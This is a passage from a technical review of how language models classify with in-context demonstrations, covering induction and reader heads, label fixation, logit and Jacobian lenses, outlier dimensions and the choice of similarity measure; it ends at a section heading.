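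Narnoli and Surdeanu argue that language models behave like the classifiers when the demonstrations are relevant to the query. A person judged the relevance of every demonstration for 50 queries per dataset. For a headline about airlines agreeing to cut flights at O'Hare airport in Chicago, nine of the ten demonstrations counted as relevant because they covered the same deal. GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours tended to agree more, as measured by kappa, on datasets with more relevant demonstrations. The correlation between relevance and kappa was 0.73 for ten demonstrations and 0.80 for twenty.

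Each of these correlations comes from six datasets, so even 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Implicit Prompts also fits the pattern poorly, since its demonstrations were among the most relevant but its kappa was low. When Qwen-7B-Chat judged the relevance of its own demonstrations, the correlation was close to zero. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that they didn't test whether relevance causes the agreement, which would require giving the same model good and bad demonstrations for the same task.

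They compared answers given with ten poor demonstrations to answers given with none. GPT-4o-mini's answers barely changed on AuTexTification (kappa 0.96), which supports the idea that a model relies on what it learned in training when the demonstrations don't help. On SemEval-2019, however, kappa was only 0.13, so the poor demonstrations must have changed many of its answers.

The paper also concludes that the models behaved slightly more like nearest neighbours than like logistic regression, but the difference is very small. On the 50 queries per dataset with ten demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini's average kappa was 0.49 with nearest neighbours and 0.48 with logistic regression. For Llama 3.1 8B with twenty demonstrations, logistic regression was closer, at 0.61 against 0.56. The two classifiers also used different features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning method.

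A model may agree with nearest neighbours without comparing texts. Models can be biased towards the most frequent label in the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-3, and this bias would produce the same agreement. On AG News, all ten demonstrations had the same label for about half of the queries, and GPT-4o-mini gave that label 99% of the time. On the other queries, it gave the majority label 82% of the time.

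One of Hidden Calibration's largest gains was on AG News. With four demonstrations and a minimal prompt, Llama 3 8B's label scores had a macro F1 of 9.8, while its centroids reached 84.5. Narnoli and Surdeanu tested Llama 3.1 8B, a later version trained to follow instructions. When they gave it ten similar examples and let it write its answer, it was 88% accurate. The models and measures differ, but the centroids' large gain seems likely to reflect a poor prompt more than a limit on how well such a model can answer.

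Counting the labels in the prompt and choosing the most common one can predict nine in ten of GPT-4o-mini's answers on AG News without access to its hidden states. If a centroid ranking matched the model's answers equally often on such a task, that would be weak evidence about what happens inside the model. To provide stronger evidence, the ranking would have to predict the answers better than the count does, especially on queries where the model's answer differs from the majority label.

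## How examples in the prompt change the label scores

Adding demonstrations to a prompt does not change the unembedding vectors, so it can affect the label scores only through the hidden state h. Demonstrations might move the hidden states of different classes further apart, and might also turn the difference between those hidden states towards the direction that the output layer uses. Yang and colleagues measured both effects in seven Llama and Gemma models and found that demonstrations mostly change the direction of the difference and do little to increase its size.

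### Separability, alignment and the limit on accuracy

Suppose each of n queries has one of two correct labels, A or B, and h_i is the final hidden state for query i. For any unit vector v, we classify query i as A if h_i·v ≥ 0 and as B otherwise. The separability S(v) is the share of queries this rule classifies correctly. The maximum separability, S*, is the highest S(v) over all unit vectors.

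Yang and colleagues prove that a model without a bias term can't have an accuracy above S*. The model's own choice between the two labels is one of these rules, because it prefers A when h_i·(u_A − u_B) is positive. Dividing by the length of u_A − u_B doesn't change the sign, so the model's direction is

w = (u_A − u_B) / ‖u_A − u_B‖.

If A and B were the only tokens and ties went to A, the model's accuracy would be exactly S(w), which can't exceed the maximum. Other tokens can only lower it. When one of them has the highest logit, the answer is wrong, and otherwise the model gives the same label as before. Therefore

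accuracy ≤ S(w) ≤ S*.

One inequality in the published proof points the wrong way, but the theorem is correct.

Accuracy must equal S* if two conditions hold. One of the two labels must outscore every other token on every query, which the paper calls output alignment. The direction w must also achieve maximum separability, which the paper calls directional alignment. Accuracy can equal S* without output alignment, for example if another token scores highest only on queries that the model would have got wrong anyway.

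The four reviews from the previous section, with u_positive − u_negative = (1, 0.5), show how alignment can improve while separability stays the same. In the second row below, the first entry of each hidden state shrinks from 2 to 0.25.

| Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Logit differences, positive | Logit differences, negative | Accuracy | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (−2, 1) | (2, −1), (−2, −1) | 2.5, −1.5 | 1.5, −2.5 | 50% | 100% |
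| (0.25, 1), (−0.25, 1) | (0.25, −1), (−0.25, −1) | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.75 | 100% | 100% |

The second entry separates the classes perfectly in both rows, but the model does well only once the first entry is small.

With more than two classes, the correct label must score higher than every other label. The accuracy is at most the average of the maximum separabilities for all pairs of classes, with each pair weighted by its number of queries. This bound is usually loose, and the paper's conditions for equality hold only if the model answers every query correctly.

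### When separability and alignment rise

Yang and colleagues tested models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Three were for classifying single texts, such as film reviews, and three were for judging whether one sentence followed from another.

Trying every direction is impossible, so they estimated separability by training a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states at a layer and testing it on the other half. They measured output alignment as the accuracy of the logit lens. One of their measures of directional alignment divides the gap between the class averages by the spread within each class, both measured along w. In the table above, this ratio rises from 0.5 to 4.

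Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low at first and jumped in later layers. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the jump for film reviews came at about layer 21. The researchers also applied the logit lens to the directions along which the hidden states varied most. This gave unrelated tokens at layer 20 and "negative" at layer 21.

The layers after the jump mostly kept the directions related to the labels and removed others, much as the example shrinks the first entry. When the researchers did some of this filtering by hand, keeping only the ten directions with the most variation, the accuracy of the logit lens rose by more than 10 percentage points at some layers, especially just after the jump. A single direction was sometimes enough for two labels, but with six labels, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.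 In the last few layers, the pattern reversed and the accuracy of the lens dipped slightly.

Llama 2 70B's average accuracy rose from 0.24% without demonstrations to 80.57% with eight, but separability was similar in both cases. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 also barely changed separability, while alignment improved steadily. The hidden states therefore contained information about the text's class even without demonstrations.

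The gain of 80 points overstates how much better the model became at choosing between the classes. Guessing among the permitted labels would give about 39% accuracy on average, so a model with 0.24% accuracy almost always outputs something other than a permitted label. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning which words count as answers. The measures of directional alignment exclude non-label tokens and also rose, so the demonstrations improved the choice between labels too.

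*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) approximates the effect of demonstrations with a matrix W. For a hidden state h and a label with class representation u, W changes the label's score from h·u to (h + Wh)·u. This equals h·(u + Wᵀu), so in this approximation, adding demonstrations has the same effect as replacing each label's class representation u with u + Wᵀu.

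These results help explain why the centroid and label-score rankings can disagree at the same layer. Before alignment rises sharply, the centroids may identify the correct class while the label scores are nearly useless.

The choice of label words also affects the scores. Yang and colleagues replaced "true", "maybe" and "false" in the demonstrations with the symbols @, # and !. In Llama 2 70B, "False" appeared among the main directions at layer 24, but the symbols appeared only at layer 45, and the two sets of labels then competed through the final layer. At layer 30, a ranking of the original words might therefore identify the correct class well, even though the scores for the symbols the model should answer with are not yet useful.

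All of these measures use the correct labels, so they don't show when a wrong answer forms.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

An attention head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. An induction head puts its weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

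Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:". At the final colon, a previous-token head attends to "Answer". An induction head attends to "negative", which followed the earlier colon, and copies information about that label into h.

They ranked all heads by how strongly their attention fitted each pattern and set the outputs of the top 10% to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. Their score for induction heads measures attention from the final position to the label tokens, so heads that attend to labels without copying them may also score highly.

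| Model | All heads | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
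| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |

Removing previous-token heads substantially lowered separability, while removing induction heads severely reduced alignment but left separability largely intact. The researchers conclude that previous-token heads help carry the content of the query into h, and that induction heads add the label information that the output layer can use.

The evidence is clearest for the three largest models, where removing random heads made little difference. In the four smaller models, removing random heads lowered performance by 27 to 38 points, so part of the drop from removing the selected heads may come from losing a tenth of all heads, regardless of what those heads do.

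Without induction heads, accuracy falls far below the 39% expected from guessing among the labels, to 2.50% for Llama 2 70B. It can fall this low because any other token in the vocabulary can outscore the labels. The 2.50% therefore doesn't show how well the model still ranked the labels, which could be measured by computing accuracy over the permitted labels alone.

Induction heads can also help when the correct label isn't in the demonstrations. In another test, the models had to name a famous person's profession after four demonstrations with other professions. Llama 2 70B was right on 58% of the 90 queries. Its accuracy fell to 38% without induction heads and to 1% without previous-token heads. The induction heads may have helped by indicating that the answer should be a profession. In Llama 3 8B, however, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing previous-token heads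 did.

### Matching the query with the demonstrations

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) presents evidence that some heads select a label by comparing the class of the query with the class of each demonstration. Induction by identical tokens can't explain how a model chooses between two labels, because every label in the prompt follows the same colon, so matching colons doesn't favor "positive" over "negative".

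The experiments used versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning. Many prompts had invented labels. For example, a complaint about cold soup might be labeled "bar" and a pleasant evening with friends "foo". Since "foo" and "bar" have no established link with sentiment, the model can infer the mapping only from the demonstrations.

In their account, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the hidden state at the label. That position then holds both the label and the class. Later, about ninety heads, which they call readers, compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels of the matching classes.

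The comparison uses the standard attention formula. From the hidden state h at the final position, a head computes a vector q = W_Q h, usually called the query vector, although it is different from the query text. From the hidden state r_j at each position j, it computes a key k_j = W_K r_j and a value v_j = W_V r_j. Leaving aside normalization and the encoding of positions, the score and weight of position j are

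ℓ_j = q·k_j / √d,

a_j = exp(ℓ_j) / (exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_T)),

where d is the number of entries in q and T is the number of positions. The head adds up the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_j, and writes a transformed version of the sum into h.

The dot product can also be written as

q·k_j = (W_Q h)·(W_K r_j) = h·(W_QᵀW_K r_j).

Each demonstration supplies its own class representation, W_QᵀW_K r_j, and the model itself computes the dot product of that vector with h. In this case, matching by similarity is part of how the model produces its answer.

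The comparison needs the matrices W_Q and W_K. If h = (1, 0) and r_j = (0, 1), then h·r_j is 0, but hᵀW_QᵀW_K r_j is 1 if W_QᵀW_K swaps the two coordinates. Something similar seems to happen in Qwen. Two heads write much of the information about the query's class into h, and the direction they write has a cosine of only 0.07 with the direction that stores the class at the labels. Ranking the demonstrations by h·r_j could therefore miss a match that the reader heads detect.

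### Evidence for stored classes and labels

To test this account, Gao and Gao ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. They inserted keys or values from one run into the other and measured the effect on the margin. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. For single-token labels, it equals the difference between the two logits.

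First, the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. Inserting the values from eight strong readers in Qwen lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while inserting their keys raised it by 0.56. The label's identity therefore reaches the answer mainly through the values.

They then kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class. Inserting the same readers' keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, and inserting their values raised it by 0.10. The sentence's class therefore affects the margin mainly through the keys. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

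This bears on whether models compare a query with prototypes or with individual examples. The readers attend to individual demonstrations, as exemplar theory would suggest, but they mostly compare classes. In these tasks, details of a sentence beyond its class had little effect on the answer. Comparing topics or wording, as the nearest-neighbours classifier in Narnoli and Surdeanu's study does, would be a different kind of matching even if it gave the same answers.

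A model can also fail because the class is missing from its hidden states. On a rule that the model couldn't learn from demonstrations, the researchers wrote the class directly into the hidden states at the matching labels and at the query. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later heads could use the class once it was there.

### How much attention the matching labels receive

The attention formula also predicts how the readers' weights change with the prompt. Suppose there are N labels in the demonstrations, and n of them belong to the query's class. Give each matching label the score L and each of the others a score of 0. All other positions together contribute a constant C to the denominator. The share of attention on the matching labels is then

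m = n exp(L) / (n exp(L) + (N − n) + C).

Gao and Gao wrote C as the sum of two constants, one for ordinary tokens and one for the first position in the prompt. Only their sum affects m, so the data can determine just two numbers per head, L and C. The first position matters because it acts as an attention sink, where a head puts weight it doesn't use elsewhere.

For example, let L = 2.5 and C = 20. If twelve demonstrations are split evenly between two classes, six labels match and receive 74% of the attention. If they are split evenly among six classes, two labels match and receive 45%. The strongest readers in Qwen had similar shares.

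With twelve demonstrations, the fitted formula was within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also predicted the results for prompts with one demonstration per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04. But with eighteen demonstrations, the median errors rose to 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. In longer prompts, mostly the same total attention was split across more matching labels. For example, one head put 18% of its attention on six matching labels and 19% on nine.

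The readers also depend on whether any label has appeared more than once. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 60–80% of the time with two. The hidden state at the end of the prompt contains a direction that indicates repetition, which Gao and Gao call a gate. When no label repeats, most of the readers' attention goes to the sink. In the example with six matching labels, raising C from 20 to 500 would have a similar effect, reducing the matching labels' share of attention from 74% to 13%.

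Adding the repetition signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's attention score relative to the matching labels. For three strong readers in Qwen, it fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats. The difference in score between matching and non-matching labels changed by less than 0.5, so the signal mainly controls whether the readers attend to the labels at all.

The readers account for only part of this effect. When the researchers removed the signal from the readers' query vectors but left it everywhere else, the gain in the margin shrank by only a quarter to a third. They couldn't identify how the rest reached the answer. The gate's strength also varies between models. On prompts where no label repeated, Qwen answered with a label 10% of the time and Llama did so 67% of the time.

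A low label score at a middle layer can therefore have two causes. The hidden state may not contain the query's class clearly, or the readers may not be copying labels from that prompt. Adding a second demonstration for each class would help distinguish these causes.

### From copied labels to the final scores

Gao and Gao also measured how much of the answer depends on the readers. They compared prompts that differed in the class of a sentence, then inserted the outputs of twenty readers from one run into the other. In Qwen, this produced 60% of the difference between the prompts (1.08 of 1.80 nats), and 57% for a second set of labels (0.54 of 0.95 nats). Twenty readers accounted for about half of the difference in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

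Most of the readers' effect in Qwen is indirect. About a quarter to a third of it passes through attention heads in the last six layers, and about 40% passes through late feed-forward blocks. The rest reaches the logits directly. Splitting the final logit difference by component would therefore understate the readers' role. On prompts with an average margin of 0.68 nats, attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats directly, while attention in layers 21–29, where the strongest readers are, contributed 0.14.

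Other heads lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. Removing 24 of them raised Qwen's average margin by 1.39 nats, but also biased the model towards the last label in the prompt. These heads are in layers 22–34, counting from zero, so a label ranking taken partway through that range may favour recent labels more than the final answer does.

Labels with their own meaning complicate the account further. When the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's average margin was 5.40 nats. Exchanging the two words in the demonstrations reduced it to 0.35. If M is the first margin and M′ is the second, the part that follows the demonstrations is

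(M + M′) / 2 = 2.88,

and the part that follows the meaning of the words is

(M − M′) / 2 = 2.53.

The circuit of readers accounts for the part of the score difference that follows the demonstrations. The other part comes mostly from outside the circuit, so matching the query with the demonstrations explains only about half of the difference for these labels. The balance between the two parts also changed with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the margin with exchanged labels rose from −0.03 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 nats at 8 billion.

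Swapping invented labels is a simple way to test whether the class scores at one layer reflect the text or the model's answer. Suppose the demonstrations first label pleasant texts "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then swap the two labels. A score that reflects the text should stay about the same, while one that reflects the answer should favour the other label. In Qwen, a centroid for pleasant texts could identify them before the readers have copied any labels, but at that point the scores of "foo" and "bar" should depend little on the query.

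These experiments support similarity matching much more directly than Ren and colleagues' falling curves do, because each main step was tested with an intervention and a control. But the setting is narrow, with short sentences, mostly two classes and no more than twelve demonstrations in most tests. No single reader was necessary. Removing one reader from Qwen had an effect of at most 0.09 nats, so finding one head that matches the query with its class would explain little of the answer.

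### Demonstrations that all have the same label

Attention can also lead a model to ignore the query's meaning. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) had models classify short descriptions of dogs and cats. In one condition, all eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and the query described a dog. In the control condition, the demonstrations had equal numbers of both labels.

| Model | Accuracy, all labels "cat" | Accuracy, balanced labels |
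|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

An answer counts as correct here if "dog" has a higher probability than "cat". Since all the queries describe dogs, a model that always prefers "cat" scores 0%, and one that always prefers "dog" scores 100%. The models that scored 0% therefore preferred the label in the prompt on every query. For the same reason, the scores of 51–56% for the smallest models don't show that they could tell dogs from cats. The result for Qwen3-8B is the most informative, because that model did well with balanced labels. It was still right on 42% of queries when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but fell to 0% when all eight were.

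The key-matching circuit may explain this. If every demonstration has the label "cat", every label position holds the same value, so a reader will copy "cat" whether it matches the query with one of them or with none in particular. The repeated label should also open the gate. Only the meaning of the words would then favour "dog". Liu didn't test this explanation, but it fits another result. One demonstration with the correct label restored accuracy to 100% when placed just before the query, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

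Liu traced the effect in Pythia-1B by inserting attention outputs from a run with balanced labels into a run with the same query where every label was "cat". Replacing the outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. By the paper's estimate, this recovered 98.4% of the gap. Across all 560 sets of three layers, the average recovery was 18%, and only one set recovered more than this one.

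Inserting the outputs of four heads recovered 87.6% of the gap. But setting the outputs of the most influential heads to zero didn't reduce the model's preference for "cat", and it made the balanced run less accurate. So these heads can carry enough information to change the answer, but the effect doesn't depend on them alone.

That information might be the class of the query, or just the fact that "dog" is one of the labels in use. The patching can't distinguish these, because either would raise the probability of "dog" when every query describes a dog. Repeating the test with queries about cats would distinguish them, because only information about the query should then favour "cat".

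The meaning of the labels mattered even less when they were nonsense words. When each demonstration was labeled with one of five words such as "foo" or "vex", those five words together received 42–67% of the probability, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. This could also be a sensible reading of the prompt, since its eight examples show that the answer should be a nonsense word.

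A test with four animals suggests that some models can predict a suitable label even when it is absent from the demonstrations. The demonstrations had the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish", and the queries described dogs. Pythia-1B almost never chose "dog", but Llama-3.2-1B chose it on 44% of queries and Qwen3-8B on 46%.

The strongest evidence that the answer changes between layers comes from applying the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. When every demonstration had the label "cat", "dog" still scored above "cat" on nearly 100% of queries at layers 9–11, but on 0% by layer 14. A ranking at layer 10 would therefore almost always favor the correct answer, which the model almost never gives.

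Liu interprets this as the model computing the correct answer and then overriding it. However, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can favour a token regardless of the text, and a constant preference for "dog" in the middle layers would give the same result. Scoring descriptions of cats at those layers would distinguish between these explanations. If "cat" ranked first, the hidden states would contain the correct answer, but if "dog" still ranked first, the near-perfect score would reflect a bias in the readout.

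## How vector length and the choice of measure change the ranking

A class can score highest on every query because of its vector rather than the texts. In 2026, a self-described beginner ran into several forms of this problem while trying to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, and reported the failure on an online forum.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

The forum post compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on versions of GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters. For 60 held-out prompts, the author checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one, with a near tie at the remaining layer. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the Jacobian lens was worse at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens also did worse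 on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more surprising because its average includes effects on later tokens.

Both lenses end with GPT-2's final normalization, which adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of the text. This amount correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the earliest layer, subtracting it worsened the rank of the model's own top token, out of about 50,000 tokens, from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from favouring common tokens.

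The Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers once all but the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix were set to zero. But across the 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining matrix entries traced back to two outlier dimensions, which are components of the hidden state that have extreme values for most inputs. A comma is often a plausible next token, so a lens that nearly always puts commas first can achieve a respectable rank without using the text.

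This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the author fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on many other models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a mostly successful replication on a model with 27 billion parameters. Still, the author's checks would be useful for any class ranking. A researcher can count how many different classes ever rank first and test whether a class's average score depends on how common its name is.

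### Constants and long vectors

Adding a constant to a class's score distorts the ranking by raising that score by the same amount on every query. A long class vector distorts it by multiplying the score instead, which makes positive scores higher and negative scores lower.

Suppose the vector for "sad" has length 2, the vector for "gloomy" has length 1, and h has length 10. If both vectors have a cosine of 0.1 with h, the scores are 2 for "sad" and 1 for "gloomy". If both cosines are −0.1, the scores are −2 and −1, so "gloomy" ranks higher. Averaged over many queries, neither label has an advantage. But a list of the top ten tokens in a vocabulary includes only the highest scores, so tokens with long vectors will appear in it more often than they would if tokens were ranked by cosine.

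*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that English words may rank highly under the Jacobian lens when the prompt is in another language because English tokens, being more common, may have longer unembedding vectors. Nanda presents this as a conjecture and still thinks the evidence as a whole favours the view that the model represents concepts in English by default.

### When a few entries decide the similarity

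Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but it doesn't protect against outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine of two vectors a and b into one term per entry:

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁/(‖a‖‖b‖) + … + a_d b_d/(‖a‖‖b‖).

One study measured how much each entry of a hidden state contributes to cosine similarity, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. It used four models whose hidden states have 768 entries. In the last layer of GPT-2, three entries accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In one layer of XLNet, a single entry accounted for more than 99%.

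An entry can make a large average contribution to cosine similarity without explaining why one pair is more similar than another. For example, an entry that is always 100 raises every cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant entries and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In GPT-2's last layer, removing the top three entries left only 23% explained. In XLNet's last layer, removing one of the 768 entries left just 3%, so a single entry could determine whether two texts were close neighbours or far apart.

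These entries responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. This matters less if every hidden state is read at a colon that ends the prompt, as in most of the classification prompts described earlier. But if a researcher reads h from the last token of each text, the ranking could partly depend on whether the text ends with a full stop.

An outlier entry can make the dot product favor the wrong class even when that entry barely varies. As an invented example, let h = (100, 3), with centroids c_A = (100, 3) and c_B = (101, −3). Only the second entry reflects sentiment, and h is identical to the centroid of A.

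| Measure | Class A | Class B | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10,009 | 10,091 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.998 | A |
| Dot product after subtracting (100.5, 0) from h | −41 | −59.5 | A |

The first entries of the centroids differ by only 1, perhaps because of which texts the researcher happened to pick. The dot product multiplies that difference by 100, giving B a 100-point advantage that outweighs A's 18-point advantage from sentiment. The cosine favors the right class here, but by only 0.002. If the first entry varied widely between texts, cosines and distances could also favor the wrong class.

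Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual entries to zero and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the entries that dominated the cosine made almost no difference. A similarity score in these models can therefore depend mostly on entries that barely affect the output.

### Outlier dimensions in newer models

In newer models, outlier dimensions often affect the output. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. It counted a dimension as an outlier if the typical size of its values was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions.

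Llama 3 8B had 12 such entries. Setting them to zero lowered the share of next tokens it predicted correctly from 49.2% to 41.8%, whereas zeroing 12 random entries had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only those 12 entries, the model predicted only 150 different tokens, mostly very common ones such as "in", "and" and the comma.

The outlier dimensions acted much like a constant. Even when Pythia 12B correctly predicted "States", they added about 5 to the logit of "the", so the remaining 5,084 entries had to raise the logit of "States" enough to overcome this.

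Macocco and colleagues found this preference for common tokens in five of the eight models. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, the outliers' contributions to the logits almost cancelled out, and removing them reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Whether outliers are a problem therefore depends on the model and on what the ranking is for. In Llama 3, removing them might make centroids better at separating topics, but it would also remove part of the computation that produces the model's answer.

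Unusually long hidden states still occur in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from 2026. In the replication on this model, Nanda and his colleagues skipped the first four tokens of each text for this reason. These extremes occur at particular positions, unlike the outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied, which were present for most inputs. Both could affect a centroid that averages over every token in a text.

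### Equal dot products with different cosines

The sizes of individual entries can also be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender systems that predict which items a user will like from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If we multiply the first entry of every user vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every item vector by 10, the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change.

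For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing both first entries by 10 gives (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), whose cosine is −0.98. Multiplying them by 10 instead gives a cosine of 0.98. Two items in the same recommender can therefore appear nearly opposite or nearly identical, depending on the scaling. Steck and colleagues worked out one case in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item.

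The proof covers linear models trained with a penalty on the product of the user and item matrices. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does in larger networks, it fixes the scale of each entry, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they don't demonstrate this. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues in response that the problem comes from training objectives that leave angles unconstrained, not from the cosine itself.

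### Why centroid scores depend on the coordinates

A language model's output layer has a similar freedom. Suppose we multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect can be undone, and every unembedding vector by M⁻ᵀ, the inverse of Mᵀ. The two changes cancel:

(Mh)·(M⁻ᵀu) = hᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀu = h·u.

Every logit stays the same, so every answer does too. But a centroid is an average of hidden states, so it becomes Mc, and its score becomes

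(Mh)·(Mc) = hᵀMᵀMc.

This equals h·c for all vectors only if MᵀM is the identity matrix, which means that M is a rotation or a reflection.

The first section's example had h = (2, 1), c_A = (1, 0.5) and c_B = (3, 0). Let M stretch the second axis tenfold, so h becomes (2, 10). If the class vectors are centroids, they become (1, 5) and (3, 0). If they are unembedding vectors, their second entries shrink tenfold instead, giving (1, 0.05) and (3, 0).

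| Class vectors | A and B before | A and B after | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vectors | 2.5 and 6 | 2.5 and 6 | B both times |
| Centroids | 2.5 and 6 | 52 and 6 | changes from B to A |

Stretching the space can also change the ranking by Euclidean distance. In this example, stretching the second axis leaves A's centroid the nearest to h. But stretching tenfold along the direction (1, 1) moves A's centroid to a distance of 10.6 from h while B's stays at 1.41, so B's becomes the nearest.

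A Jacobian lens vector behaves like an unembedding vector because it measures how a logit responds to h. The weights of a linear probe trained without a penalty on their size also behave like an unembedding vector. A difference between two average hidden states behaves like a centroid. A first principal component is even less predictable, because stretching an axis can change which direction varies most. This applies to the emotion vectors of Ren and colleagues, whose dot products with h are no more natural a measure than those of centroids.

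Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and average hidden states are both lists of d numbers, but they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates M. No rule except mapping everything to zero converts one kind of vector into the other consistently under every invertible M, so a researcher has to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, before comparing them.

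### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose using meaning to choose M in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Training can't favour one M over another, because it depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities. They argue that the directions for largely unrelated concepts should be at right angles. For example, whether a word is French or English has little to do with whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product that makes such directions perpendicular causal.

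To estimate it, they assume that learning one such concept's value for a randomly chosen vocabulary word reveals almost nothing about the other's. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. The causal inner product of two directions a and b between unembedding vectors is then

aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

For hidden states, the matching formula uses Σ itself:

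score = hᵀΣc.

The transformation M turns Σ into M⁻ᵀΣM⁻¹, so the Ms cancel and the score doesn't change. If Σ starts as the identity matrix, stretching the second axis changes its second diagonal entry to 0.01. The score for A is then 2·1 + 0.01·10·5 = 2.5 and the score for B is 6, as before.

This score is the covariance, across all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logits that h would produce and those that c would produce. A class scores highly if its centroid raises and lowers the logits of the same tokens as the query's hidden state. Steck and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a recommender's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

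Park and colleagues tested their inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They estimated directions for 27 concepts from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and found that most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles. Directions for related concepts, such as different verb forms, had larger inner products.

This is weaker support than it seems. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same kind of orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so we would expect near-right angles even without any relationship to meaning. Yao and colleagues, citing the same critique, add that whitening can also produce them. Whitening rescales vectors to remove correlations between their entries, as Σ⁻¹ does here.

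The formula also leaves one number free for each dimension. Park and colleagues set these numbers to 1 for convenience and say they have no principle for choosing them. They also don't address middle layers or test whether hᵀΣc ranks classes better than h·c does. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on the causal inner product, but for classification that product is best treated as one more measure to test.

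### What normalization rules out

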